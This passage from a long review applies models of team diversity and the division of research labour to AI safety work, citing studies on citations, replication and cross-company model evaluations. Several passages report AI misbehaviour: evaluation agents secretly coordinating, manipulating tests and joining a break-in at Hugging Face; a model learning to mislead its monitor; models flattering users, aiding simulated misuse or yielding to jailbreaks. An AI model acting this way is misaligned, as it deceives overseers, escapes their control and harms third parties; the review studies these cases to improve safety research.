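|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If every starting point is equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two average 0.69. A team of two copies of solver 1 still averages 0.75, because both get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. For example, from a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 to c, and solver 1 to d. Even the two weaker solvers, 2 and 3, average 0.81 as a team.

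But solvers 1 and 3 together do no better than solver 1 alone. Solver 3 behaves differently from solver 1 and has the same individual score as solver 2, yet it gets stuck everywhere that solver 1 does. A different solver helps a team only if it can get past a point where the others get stuck.

### Thompson's objections and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem as published was false because Hong and Page had not ruled out ties, so a solver could move from one solution to another of equal value without finding a better one. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson argued that the result is trivial.

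Her illustration uses a die to pick from a pool of six solvers. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and only the best fifty results are kept, they will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best solver. The premises imply that all six together always find the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes fails. So the theorem compares a team that includes all six solvers with a team of clones of the best one. Employers cannot clone applicants, and fifty real people painting a house would divide up the walls. Hong and Page had acknowledged part of this in 2004, writing that identical top performers were a by-product of their simplified, finite version and that in a more general version the best performers are merely similar.

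Thompson objected that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms, rather than the benefits of diversity. Groups she built to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median random group.

The economist Daniel Kuehn defends the theorem in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017). He calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to its validity and thinks she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, but he considers her discussion of randomisation valuable. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer disputes her point about randomness, arguing that diversity does explain the random groups' success. He also argues that the failure of Thompson's argument shows a need for clearer measures of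 diversity.

The diversity measure is odd because it compares lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different despite containing the same steps. With steps of up to 20, a group of ten can get the maximum score while using only ten of the twenty step lengths, whereas ten random solvers use about sixteen on average. On a better measure, some deliberately diverse groups regularly beat random ones, as Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, so the randomness objection fails.

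Kuehn's defence is less convincing on clones. A simple theorem can be valid and useful, but the finite theorem does not compare a varied team with a team of different, highly able individuals, which is the comparison people care about. The simulation does, so the case for diversity over ability depends mainly on the simulation.

The simulation's result is reproducible, but it depends on the landscape being random. Grim and colleagues ran the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time. Because every point's value was random, the top performers had been lucky, and their success did not carry over to other problems. On one landscape the steps 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the top solvers, but on the next two landscapes they appeared in none. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in value, so that skill on one problem did carry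 over to others like it, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups.

Other critics go further. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega removes the clones, adopts premises he considers more realistic, and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

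The theorem supports a fairly modest conclusion for AI safety. A group stops making progress only where every member is stuck, so it helps to recruit people who get stuck in different places. This applies best to work in which everyone can recognise an improvement, such as finding a new way around a safeguard. The theorem is of little use for differences in values, because its solvers all rank the solutions identically. It doesn't cover two researchers who disagree about whether political censorship counts as a safety feature. A laboratory also can't use it to decide how to divide its effort between approaches, which is a separate problem that depends on the returns to each one.

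### How differences between people help

Hong and Page wrote about differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. They warned that differences in race, gender or nationality only sometimes indicate differences of this kind, and that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust. So anyone claiming that an international team will find more errors needs to explain how its members' backgrounds would affect what they find.

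Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, give several explanations. The most obvious is that people with different backgrounds know different things. Their example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. To test whether a model could assist a biological attack, a team needs people who understand the model and people who understand what an attacker could do. Testing for medical misinformation requires people who know the patients who might believe it.

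Differences in perspective can also expose assumptions that nobody had thought to question. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how primatologists used to emphasise the role of males in forming social hierarchies and neglect the active role of females. This neglect became apparent only when more women entered the field. The earlier researchers could have repeated their observations many times without noticing it, because the problem lay in what they chose to look for.

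People also behave differently when they expect disagreement. Members of a socially uniform group tend to overestimate how much knowledge they share, so they leave information unmentioned, and some keep quiet about doubts to fit in. People in a more varied group expect to have to explain themselves, so they prepare better. When two researchers actually disagree about whether a test shows that a model is safe, each has a further reason to look for evidence and for flaws in the other's case. Fazelpour and Fleisher note that even the habit of favouring one's own side, usually a fault in an individual, can help a group, because it can keep people defending a minority view long enough for others to examine it.

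These mechanisms work only under certain conditions. Background makes little difference to routine tasks, and *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) cites earlier research in which individual ability mattered more than diversity on difficult technical or mathematical problems. Diversity mattered more when people had to estimate a quantity. Communication across languages and disciplines also takes time, and people who fear for their position will not speak up just because someone invited them to. A foreign scientist who attends a meeting but cannot criticise the host's method probably adds nothing to the result. The models cannot establish how large the benefits are in real research teams, which is an empirical question.

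### Local knowledge of languages and harms

Some errors are hard to see from outside a community. Fazelpour and Fleisher mention automatic moderation systems that disproportionately label posts in African American English as toxic, and others that fail to recognise homophobic content as hate speech. Developers often train such systems on labels from several people and settle disagreements by majority vote. Majority voting works well for Condorcet's equally competent judges, but if one labeller in five understands a dialect and the other four misread it, the vote removes the correct answer and leaves no record that anyone disagreed.

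The same difficulty arises between countries. A reviewer who reads only English cannot tell whether a model's answer in Swahili is dangerous, or whether a phrase that looks harmless in translation is a local call to violence. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco identified a shortage of multilingual safety tests. They argue that open models and tools can help by letting people in different cultures examine systems for themselves. Government institutes have since tested models together in several languages.

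Local knowledge can come from a profession as well as a place. François and colleagues cite research on speech-to-text tools that doctors use to record consultations. Some of the tools inserted racial commentary, violent language and medical treatments that nobody had mentioned. The doctor who was in the room can recognize an invented treatment that may seem plausible to an engineer who sees only the transcript.

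Coming from a place does not by itself make someone an expert on its problems. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that members of marginalised groups can gain a better understanding of certain matters, but only through shared critical reflection on their situation. Outsiders can gain it too by taking part in that reflection. An institute that appoints one person to speak for a continent has therefore misunderstood the argument. It also treats that person's errors as independent of his or her class, education and employer.

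### When a developer judges its own model

A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest. If it finds a severe flaw, it may have to delay a release and lose customers to a competitor. This can influence even honest staff, who have to decide when to stop looking, whether an ambiguous result is worth another week of testing, and how bad a behaviour must be before it goes in the report. If the same incentive pushes each of these decisions slightly towards release, the errors are all in the same direction, and adding employees to the team will not cancel them out.

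But the developer also knows the most about the model and has reasons to avoid a public failure. An outside group with brief, limited access may be independent and still find very little. Internal and outside reviews are best used together. If an internal team finds 60 per cent of the serious flaws and outsiders find a quarter of the rest, the total rises to 70 per cent, even if the outsiders would have done badly alone. A second internal team with the same training and bonus scheme might find more flaws than the outsiders but fewer that the first team had missed.

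Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. An evaluation company that depends on a developer for contracts, or for access to its next model, has a reason to avoid offending it. A government institute may feel pressure to favour its country's industry. Reviewers from several countries, with several sources of funding, are less likely to share the same interests, so comparing their reports is more likely to reveal a bias in any one of them.

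### Shared AI tools

Researchers increasingly use AI models to propose experiments, write tests and review results, which creates a common source of error even among teams in different countries. If institutes in five countries each ask the same model to look for a flaw, using similar instructions, the chance that at least one finds it may be much closer to the 30 per cent for a single reviewer than to the 83 per cent for five independent ones.

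Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, makes this argument about AI agents that carry out and review scientific work. Agents that appear to be separate may share an underlying model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement can be weak evidence. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families. He also recommends that reviewers record their assessments before seeing one another's, and that institutions keep track of which model produced what. These proposals are theoretical, and Törnberg does not measure how strongly different models' errors are correlated. Using models from different companies may also help less than it seems to, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

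Some evidence suggests that models narrow the range of ideas people see. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs, but in ten attempts the models gave only Euclid's. When asked to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6 per cent of the people on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Asking explicitly for alternatives produced more variety, but a substantial gap remained.

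Euclid's proof is correct, so this experiment shows a lack of variety rather than shared mistakes, but variety also matters when researchers search for flaws. If a researcher in Seoul and another in Nairobi ask the same model how a safeguard might fail, both could get the same few standard suggestions and then test the same few things. Their different backgrounds would help only if they went beyond the model's list.

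Keeping AI reviewers apart can also be difficult. Törnberg describes OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised attempts to manipulate the evaluations. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the evaluation system. The agents were therefore far from being 1,200 independent tests.

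Shared AI tools weaken reports that nothing is wrong, but people can still check the flaws those tools find. If an AI reviewer discovers a prompt that defeats a safeguard, people can run the prompt to confirm that it works, whichever model suggested it. When institutes in several countries all find a model safe, readers need to know which AI systems the institutes used before counting their reports as independent evidence.

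## Should researchers spread over many approaches or concentrate on the best?

Reviewers who get stuck in different places find more flaws together than reviewers who think alike. A research field also has to decide how many people should work on each approach. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that even when everyone agrees on the most promising approach, a field can do better if some of its members work on one they consider less likely to succeed.

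In Kitcher's main example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-ray work gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist chooses it. But only model-building can reveal this structure, so the community never finds it. Kitcher also discusses continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence at the time made it unreasonable.

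### Twenty researchers and two approaches

Suppose 20 researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−n/10)) and B with probability 0.4(1 − e^(−n/10)). The 0.6 and 0.4 are the chances of success with unlimited staff, and the rest of the formula describes diminishing returns. The first person on A adds almost six percentage points to its chance of success, while the twentieth adds less than one.

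If all 20 work on A, the chance of success is about 0.52. If 14 work on A and 6 on B, A succeeds with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.18. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.55 × 0.82), or about 0.55. No other split does better, though even a 10–10 split gives 0.54.

The result changes if the approaches tend to fail for the same reason. For example, both might depend on researchers being able to read a model's goals from its internal activity. The table holds each approach's chance of success fixed and varies only how strongly their outcomes are correlated.

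| Relation between the approaches | All 20 on A | 14 on A, 6 on B | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of them can work | 0.52 | 0.63 | 12–8 (0.64) |
| They are independent | 0.52 | 0.55 | 14–6 (0.55) |
| Both need an assumption that is 80 per cent likely to be true | 0.52 | 0.53 | 15–5 (0.53) |
| B can work only if A can | 0.52 | 0.50 | 20–0 (0.52) |

In the bottom row, working on B does not help if A fails, because whatever makes A unworkable also makes B unworkable. A field could therefore be better off merging two research programmes even if they have different names and staff.

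Kitcher himself assumed that only one approach could work, to keep the algebra simple. With N researchers, the best number to put on A is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approaches' chances with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people bring results (1/10 in this example). The field has more reason to divide when it is large, when its approaches respond quickly to extra people, and when they are similarly promising. Size matters for independent approaches too. With the numbers used here, a field of nine people or fewer should put everyone on A.

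Some approaches need a critical mass of researchers, so the first few achieve very little. Kitcher modelled this with an S-shaped curve, on which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If each approach needs 20 people to reach its full potential, putting everyone on A gives a 0.60 chance of at least one success, while the 14–6 split gives only about 0.52. But if eight people are enough, a field of 20 can staff both approaches fully, and the chance rises to 0.76.

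### Why researchers crowd onto the favourite

Researchers who choose the approach most likely to give them the right answer will all choose A, whatever their colleagues do. They could agree to believe in A while some of them work on B, but Kitcher points out that working on B makes sense only for people who care more about the community's success than their own.

He then imagined scientists who want only to win a prize. If an approach succeeds, each person working on it has an equal chance of winning. In the example with diminishing returns, when all 20 work on A, each has a 2.6 per cent chance of a prize, while the first person to switch to B would have a 3.8 per cent chance. People gain by switching until 15 work on A and 5 on B. The field's chance of success is then 55 per cent, almost exactly the best possible.

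Ambition works less well when an approach needs a critical mass. In the version where eight people are enough, someone who moves to B alone has less than a 2 per cent chance of a prize, compared with 3 per cent for staying on A, so nobody moves, although the field would do much better if people divided between the two. If four people move together, each has a 5 per cent chance. Kitcher concluded that some local autocracy could help, since a laboratory director can move a whole group at once.

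Scientists compete mainly for recognition, which goes almost entirely to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this rule as a way of distributing researchers so that society benefits as much as possible. A second team that makes the same discovery adds very little. If a scheme rewarded every successful team, too many researchers would choose the weaker approach, because they would get credit even for a late success. When only the first team gets credit, researchers on the weaker approach get none if the stronger one succeeds first. More people then choose the stronger approach, while some still prefer the weaker one because it is less crowded.

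Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this account assumes the first discovery is correct. Scientists get credit when a journal publishes their result, and reviewers do not repeat the experiment. He notes that when the drug company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark cancer studies, only 11 per cent of the results held up. Other scientists had cited the failed studies about as often as the successful ones. In AI safety, a researcher who repeats another group's evaluation and confirms the result would probably get little credit either. The priority rule could therefore encourage new approaches while leaving few people to check whether the existing ones work.

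Both accounts also assume that researchers know a great deal. Kitcher's selfish scientists know how many people work on each approach and how likely each is to succeed. Michael Weisberg, who criticised the two models with Ryan Muldoon, reports on his project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* that slightly weakening two of the models' assumptions changes the results. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens later examined ways the rule might fail. Lack of information is a serious problem in AI safety because companies do some of the work in secret. An academic who leaves a crowded topic may unknowingly join one that a company has already staffed.

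### How sharing results can end a line of research too early

Kitcher's scientists spread out because of what they want, but they may also stay spread out because they don't hear about each other's results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 article *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two who favour the new treatment try it, and both happen to get results that count slightly against it. Once all four hear about both results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability falls to 0.46, so nobody tries the new treatment again or discovers the mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

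Zollman's full model, which he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process:

1. Each researcher starts with a random probability, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better.
2. Those above one half try the new treatment on a batch of patients, and the others use the old one.
3. Researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. Results from the old treatment teach them nothing, because they already know its success rate.
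4. They repeat the second and third steps until everyone uses the old treatment, which ends the supply of new evidence, or until everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better.

Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network, and the new treatment was always better. Researchers arranged in a ring, each connected to two neighbours, discovered this more often than researchers who were all connected to one another. When the fully connected groups did find the right answer, they found it much faster. He then tested every possible network of up to six people. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one connection would have split the group. The five fastest networks were fully or almost fully connected.

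In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results with the new treatment reaches only a few people and the others keep testing it, while in a dense network it can discourage everyone at once. But if the old treatment is better, every network eventually settles on it, and extra connections only speed this up.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes a case from research on stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. A few kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced strong evidence that it was right. The case shows that early agreement can delay progress, but neglected ideas that succeeded are easier to remember than the many that deserved neglect.

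### When less communication helps

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) report that in Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. They reran the model with other values, using groups of ten who each made 1,000 trials per round. The ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

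The ring's advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring found it in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Smaller batches of data increased the ring's advantage, since a short run of results is more likely to mislead. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, they get little data at a time and the options are difficult to tell apart. They also cite models in which better-connected groups do better, for example when researchers sometimes try the option they consider worse.

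Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now writes that whether more connections are good or bad depends on what people are trying to learn and how.

AI safety may partly fit the conditions in which the ring did better, because its samples are often small, as in the American and British institutes' hacking tests of o1. But nobody knows how much better one safety method is than another, and the model's results depend heavily on this difference. A field that expects dangerous systems soon also does not have time to learn a hundred times more slowly for a slightly better final answer.

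Researchers can get the benefit without hiding results. In the model, the damage occurs when everyone stops testing the new treatment because they always use whichever option they currently believe is better. A funder can keep the testing going by paying a few groups to continue with an approach after disappointing early results, while all groups still share their data. This matters most for collaborations that also share funding, tools or a list of agreed research priorities, since one early disappointment could then end the work in several countries at once.

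When a group finds a flaw, keeping it secret would do real harm, because others can usually confirm it quickly and sharing it carries little risk of spreading a false belief. It is more useful for groups to form their own judgements on questions such as whether interpretability will ever detect deception reliably, where there is little evidence and a few failures prove little.

### The case for breadth in AI safety

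Researchers don't agree on what kind of system they will have to make safe. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the physicist Euan McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. One of them, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected general intelligence to grow out of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

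The wider field of AI has concentrated on the wrong approach before. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that for decades researchers neglected deep learning, the basis of today's models, for reasons that proved misguided. Meanwhile, the industry invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They see a current loss of diversity in AI research in general as a possible sign of a similar mistake.

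Safety research may have this kind of blind spot. Singer and Garzino Demo say that most alignment work assumes a single superintelligent system whose goals must match human goals. Researchers who assume this could easily overlook failures that arise between systems, such as the secret coordination among agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests.

The field also has few chances to learn from failure. A safety method can look successful until a more capable model defeats it, as when penalizing a model's suspicious written reasoning only teaches it to mislead its monitor. Kitcher, by contrast, assumed that everyone can tell whether a method's answer is correct. If every developer relied on the same method, its first obvious failure might also be a disaster. A second method based on different assumptions could expose the problem earlier, even if it were not good enough on its own.

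Many safety methods also complement one another, whereas in Kitcher's model one success is enough. A developer may need both a way to train good behaviour and a way to check that the training worked. If every researcher worked on training, nobody would develop the checks.

### The case for concentration

The main argument against breadth is lack of time. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Suppose that halving the time has the same effect as halving the number of researchers. If the 20 researchers in the worked example have half as long, the best split between independent approaches is 18–2, which is barely better than putting everyone on A. With a quarter of the time, all 20 should work on A.

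Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's interviewees, made a similar judgement about black-box evaluations and interpretability. She thought evaluations could provide up to 85 per cent of what the field needs, and interpretability might provide all of it after a breakthrough, but she doubted there was time to wait for one. Evan Hubinger disagreed about the importance of interpretability, because he thought nothing else could show fairly robustly whether a model was being deceptive. If he is right, the two approaches fail for different reasons, which strengthens the case for funding both.

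Skilled people are also scarce. A field of a million researchers should explore many directions, but a field of five probably should not. Safety researchers can leave some of the exploring to the much larger field of AI, study the dominant kind of system, and switch if another kind replaces it. This works only if they can switch quickly. AI agents may ease the shortage by taking on less promising approaches that no person has time for, though twenty copies of the same model might add little variety. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that varied teams of agents would search more widely than a single model.

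Breadth can also mean spending time on weak ideas. If one of the 14 people on A moved to a third independent approach whose chance of success could never exceed 5 per cent, the overall chance of success would fall from 0.551 to 0.540. This calculation leaves out the effort of evaluating each new proposal. It also leaves out the risk that a company mistakes a bad proposal for a good one and releases a dangerous AI model, which could do more harm than the lost time.

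These arguments support limiting the number of approaches more strongly than choosing just one. They are weakest when a neglected approach rests on different assumptions from the favourite and a small team could make quick progress on it. The forecasts are also uncertain, and slower research will still be valuable if dangerous systems arrive later than Christiano fears.

### Is the field a monoculture?

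Some researchers deny that AI safety suffers from too much agreement. Several came from machine learning and disliked the approach of early theorists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whose arguments about superintelligence shaped the field. They say many leading researchers accept only parts of those arguments. McLean also found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected.

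However, eight of his 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and four thought its members did too little independent thinking and deferred to a small group of leaders. Nine criticised its reliance on abstract theory. Hubinger defended the theorists because they did much of their work before there were highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. If so, the most promising approach changed within a few years, and the field benefited from having people who could already run experiments.

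The interviews don't show how uniform the field is. McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so they probably disagreed more than a random sample would have. But everyone he approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which left out the field's strongest critics, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part. Opinions may also vary more than the work does, since researchers who disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe could still all test the same few models with the same few methods.

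## What evidence is there that diverse and outside perspectives improve research?

Simulations can show that a varied group might do better than a uniform one, but not that real research teams work this way. Most studies of real teams use the published record, because databases list authors and citations for millions of papers. These studies usually find that diverse and international teams get more citations. Far fewer studies have examined whether these teams' results are more often correct.

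### Diverse teams and citations

AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon (2018), in *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration*, analysed about 1.05 million multi-author papers from 24 subfields of science. They scored each team's mix of ethnicities, disciplines, genders, institutions and career ages, and counted the citations each paper got within five years. Subfields with more ethnically mixed teams tended to have more citations, with a correlation of 0.77. The researchers were surprised that the mix of disciplines had one of the weakest links to citations.

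Subfields differ in many other ways, so AlShebli and colleagues also compared individual papers matched on year, field, number of authors, university ranking and the authors' earlier citations. The most ethnically diverse tenth of papers got 10.63 per cent more citations than the least diverse tenth. When they compared the more diverse half with the less diverse half, the gap was only 3.37 per cent.

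For individual scientists, the gap between those with the most and least diverse collaborators was much larger, at 47.67 per cent. This is weaker evidence, though, because the matching for scientists left out their earlier citations. Scientists who are already famous can attract more diverse collaborators, and their success would then look like a result of that diversity.

Another large study, *Patterns of diversity in biomedical coauthorships*, found that diversity of gender and expertise was associated with greater impact for most papers. According to the study, estimates can be inflated or wrong without proper controls. The two studies' findings seem to conflict on whether a mix of expertise matters much, though the studies cover different fields and measure expertise differently.

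Ethnic diversity is also a poor proxy for international work, because a laboratory in Boston can have members of five ethnicities who all trained in the same American department. Mejia, Elsamani and Kajikawa (2026) tried to separate the two in *Disentangling the collaboration premium*. They took 139,560 recent papers from six fields, including AI, and used a language model to infer each author's region of origin from their name. The model agreed with a human coder on 77 per cent of a test sample.

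Mejia and colleagues found that international AI research teams of mixed origin were 1.96 times as likely to write a paper among the most-cited 10% as teams from one institution and one region. Mixed teams within a single institution were only 1.24 times as likely. The advantage of the most diverse teams persisted when the researchers compared teams of the same size. They did not adjust for funding, seniority or institutional prestige, and they present their results only as associations. The AI papers they studied include both technical work and applied social science, and they did not examine safety research separately.

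### Why more citations need not mean better research

Selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a fifth of researchers are outstanding and their papers get 30 citations each, while everyone else's get 10, whoever the co-authors are. The outstanding researchers write half their papers with foreign colleagues, and the others write a tenth of theirs with foreign colleagues. If everyone writes the same number of papers, international papers will average about 21 citations and domestic ones about 12, even though collaboration had no effect on citations.

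International papers may also reach more readers. A paper with authors in Tokyo, Paris and São Paulo has three sets of colleagues who are likely to hear about it and cite it. And scientists can cite a false result as readily as a true one, as they did with the landmark cancer studies that Amgen failed to replicate.

Wagner, Whetsell and Mukherjee (2018), in *International Research Collaboration*, tested whether international papers are more original as well as more cited. They used about 836,000 articles from 2005 and counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that scientists rarely cite together. With field, number of authors and number of references held constant, each additional country lowered the odds that a paper was highly novel by about 5 per cent and raised the odds that it was highly conventional by about 6 per cent. They had expected international teams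 to produce more novel work.

These effects are small. About 35 per cent of the articles counted as highly novel, and each additional country lowers that share by little more than a percentage point. Wagner and colleagues suggest that time zones, working in a second language and the difficulty of sharing unspoken know-how at a distance may suppress unusual ideas, but they did not test these explanations. In *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) analysed almost 38 million papers and found that countries tended to perform similarly whether or not their papers involved international collaboration.

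A low novelty score is not necessarily bad for AI safety. If institutes in three countries repeated the same hacking test on the same model, their report would cite ordinary combinations of journals and so score low on novelty, yet it might be more useful than an original idea that nobody had checked. But these results count against the claim that international collaboration makes research more creative in general.

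### New ideas that other researchers ignore

Even if outsiders bring new ideas, a field can fail to use them. Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied about 1.2 million American doctoral theses from 1977 to 2015. They looked for the first thesis to link two scientific concepts, such as "HIV" and "monkeys", and counted how often later theses made the same link. The average thesis introduced about nine new links, and roughly half of all new links never appeared again.

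Hofstra and colleagues found that students whose gender or race was less common in their discipline introduced more new links between concepts. But later researchers took up the links introduced by women and non-white students less often than those introduced by men and white students. Hofstra and colleagues partly attribute the gender gap to women's tendency to link more distant concepts, because such links are taken up less often whoever introduces them.

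At the median level of novelty, students of the less common gender were about 3.5 per cent less likely than the others to become research faculty. Among students whose theses were much more novel (two standard deviations above the median), they were 9.5 per cent less likely.

Most new combinations of concepts are probably not discoveries, so this is evidence about variety and attention. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) also argues that Hofstra and colleagues mixed two kinds of novelty that are associated with gender in opposite ways. It finds that women contribute more of the work that bridges separate fields, and that journals undervalue individual papers of this kind. Hofstra and colleagues' data cover only American theses, so they cannot show how scientists treat ideas from abroad. An international programme could still plausibly have the same problem if it invited researchers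 from many countries but kept citing and funding the same few groups.

### Which results hold up when someone checks

A study of drugs and genes comes closer to measuring whether researchers were right. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared each claim with the results of a large set of experiments run by robots, which did not depend on what any group of scientists expected. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

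The published claims were right 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. To see why some claims replicated and others didn't, Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that concerned effects the robots had found across different conditions. They measured how far the papers behind each claim shared authors and methods. The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims with the most socially independent papers as for those with the least, and the difference was almost the same for independence of method. The odds were 64 per cent lower in the most centralized communities, where a few scientists write most of the papers, than in the least centralized.

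Papers that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for papers by separate teams. The agreement was misleading, because a claim studied only by a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper, even when it had wide support.

The study by Danchev and colleagues is the best large-scale evidence that independence makes research more reliable, but it is observational. Shared authors, shared methods and centralization tend to occur together, and when the researchers put all their measures into one model, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect. They also measured separation between teams regardless of location, so two unconnected laboratories in Chicago would count as more independent than a laboratory in Chicago and one in Shanghai that publish together. *The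 Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) concludes that the more scientists work together, the less their joint work adds to collective certainty.

### The same data in many hands

Scientists can also directly test the effect of relying on one team by giving many teams the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight tendency in the opposite direction, to 2.93, almost three times the odds of a red card. The teams chose different statistical models and adjusted for different factors, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread in results.

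In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave seventy teams brain scans of 108 people making gambling decisions and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis held. Some of these teams had produced very similar maps of brain activity and diverged only in the last steps of the analysis.

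A reader who picked one team at random would therefore have got the minority answer about one time in five. Taking the majority answer from three teams would lower that to about one in ten, if every hypothesis had been equally contentious. The usual margin of error covers only chance variation in the data, not the analyst's choices, so it understates the uncertainty. An AI evaluation involves many such choices, including how to word the prompts, how many attempts to allow and how to grade the answers.

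Neither experiment shows that the majority was right. If the football records had left out something important, all 29 teams would have been missing it. The experiments also give no particular reason to seek perspectives from other countries, since they did not compare teams from one country with teams from several.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Companies have tried something similar with AI models. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published two reports, both called *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, in which each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. For the tests, they relaxed some of the outer safeguards that ordinary users face.

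Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models. But the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with simulated misuse, such as requests for help with drug synthesis or planning an attack. Every model Anthropic examined except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or endorse their delusions.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following the developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with those instructions. They did worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on tests of jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

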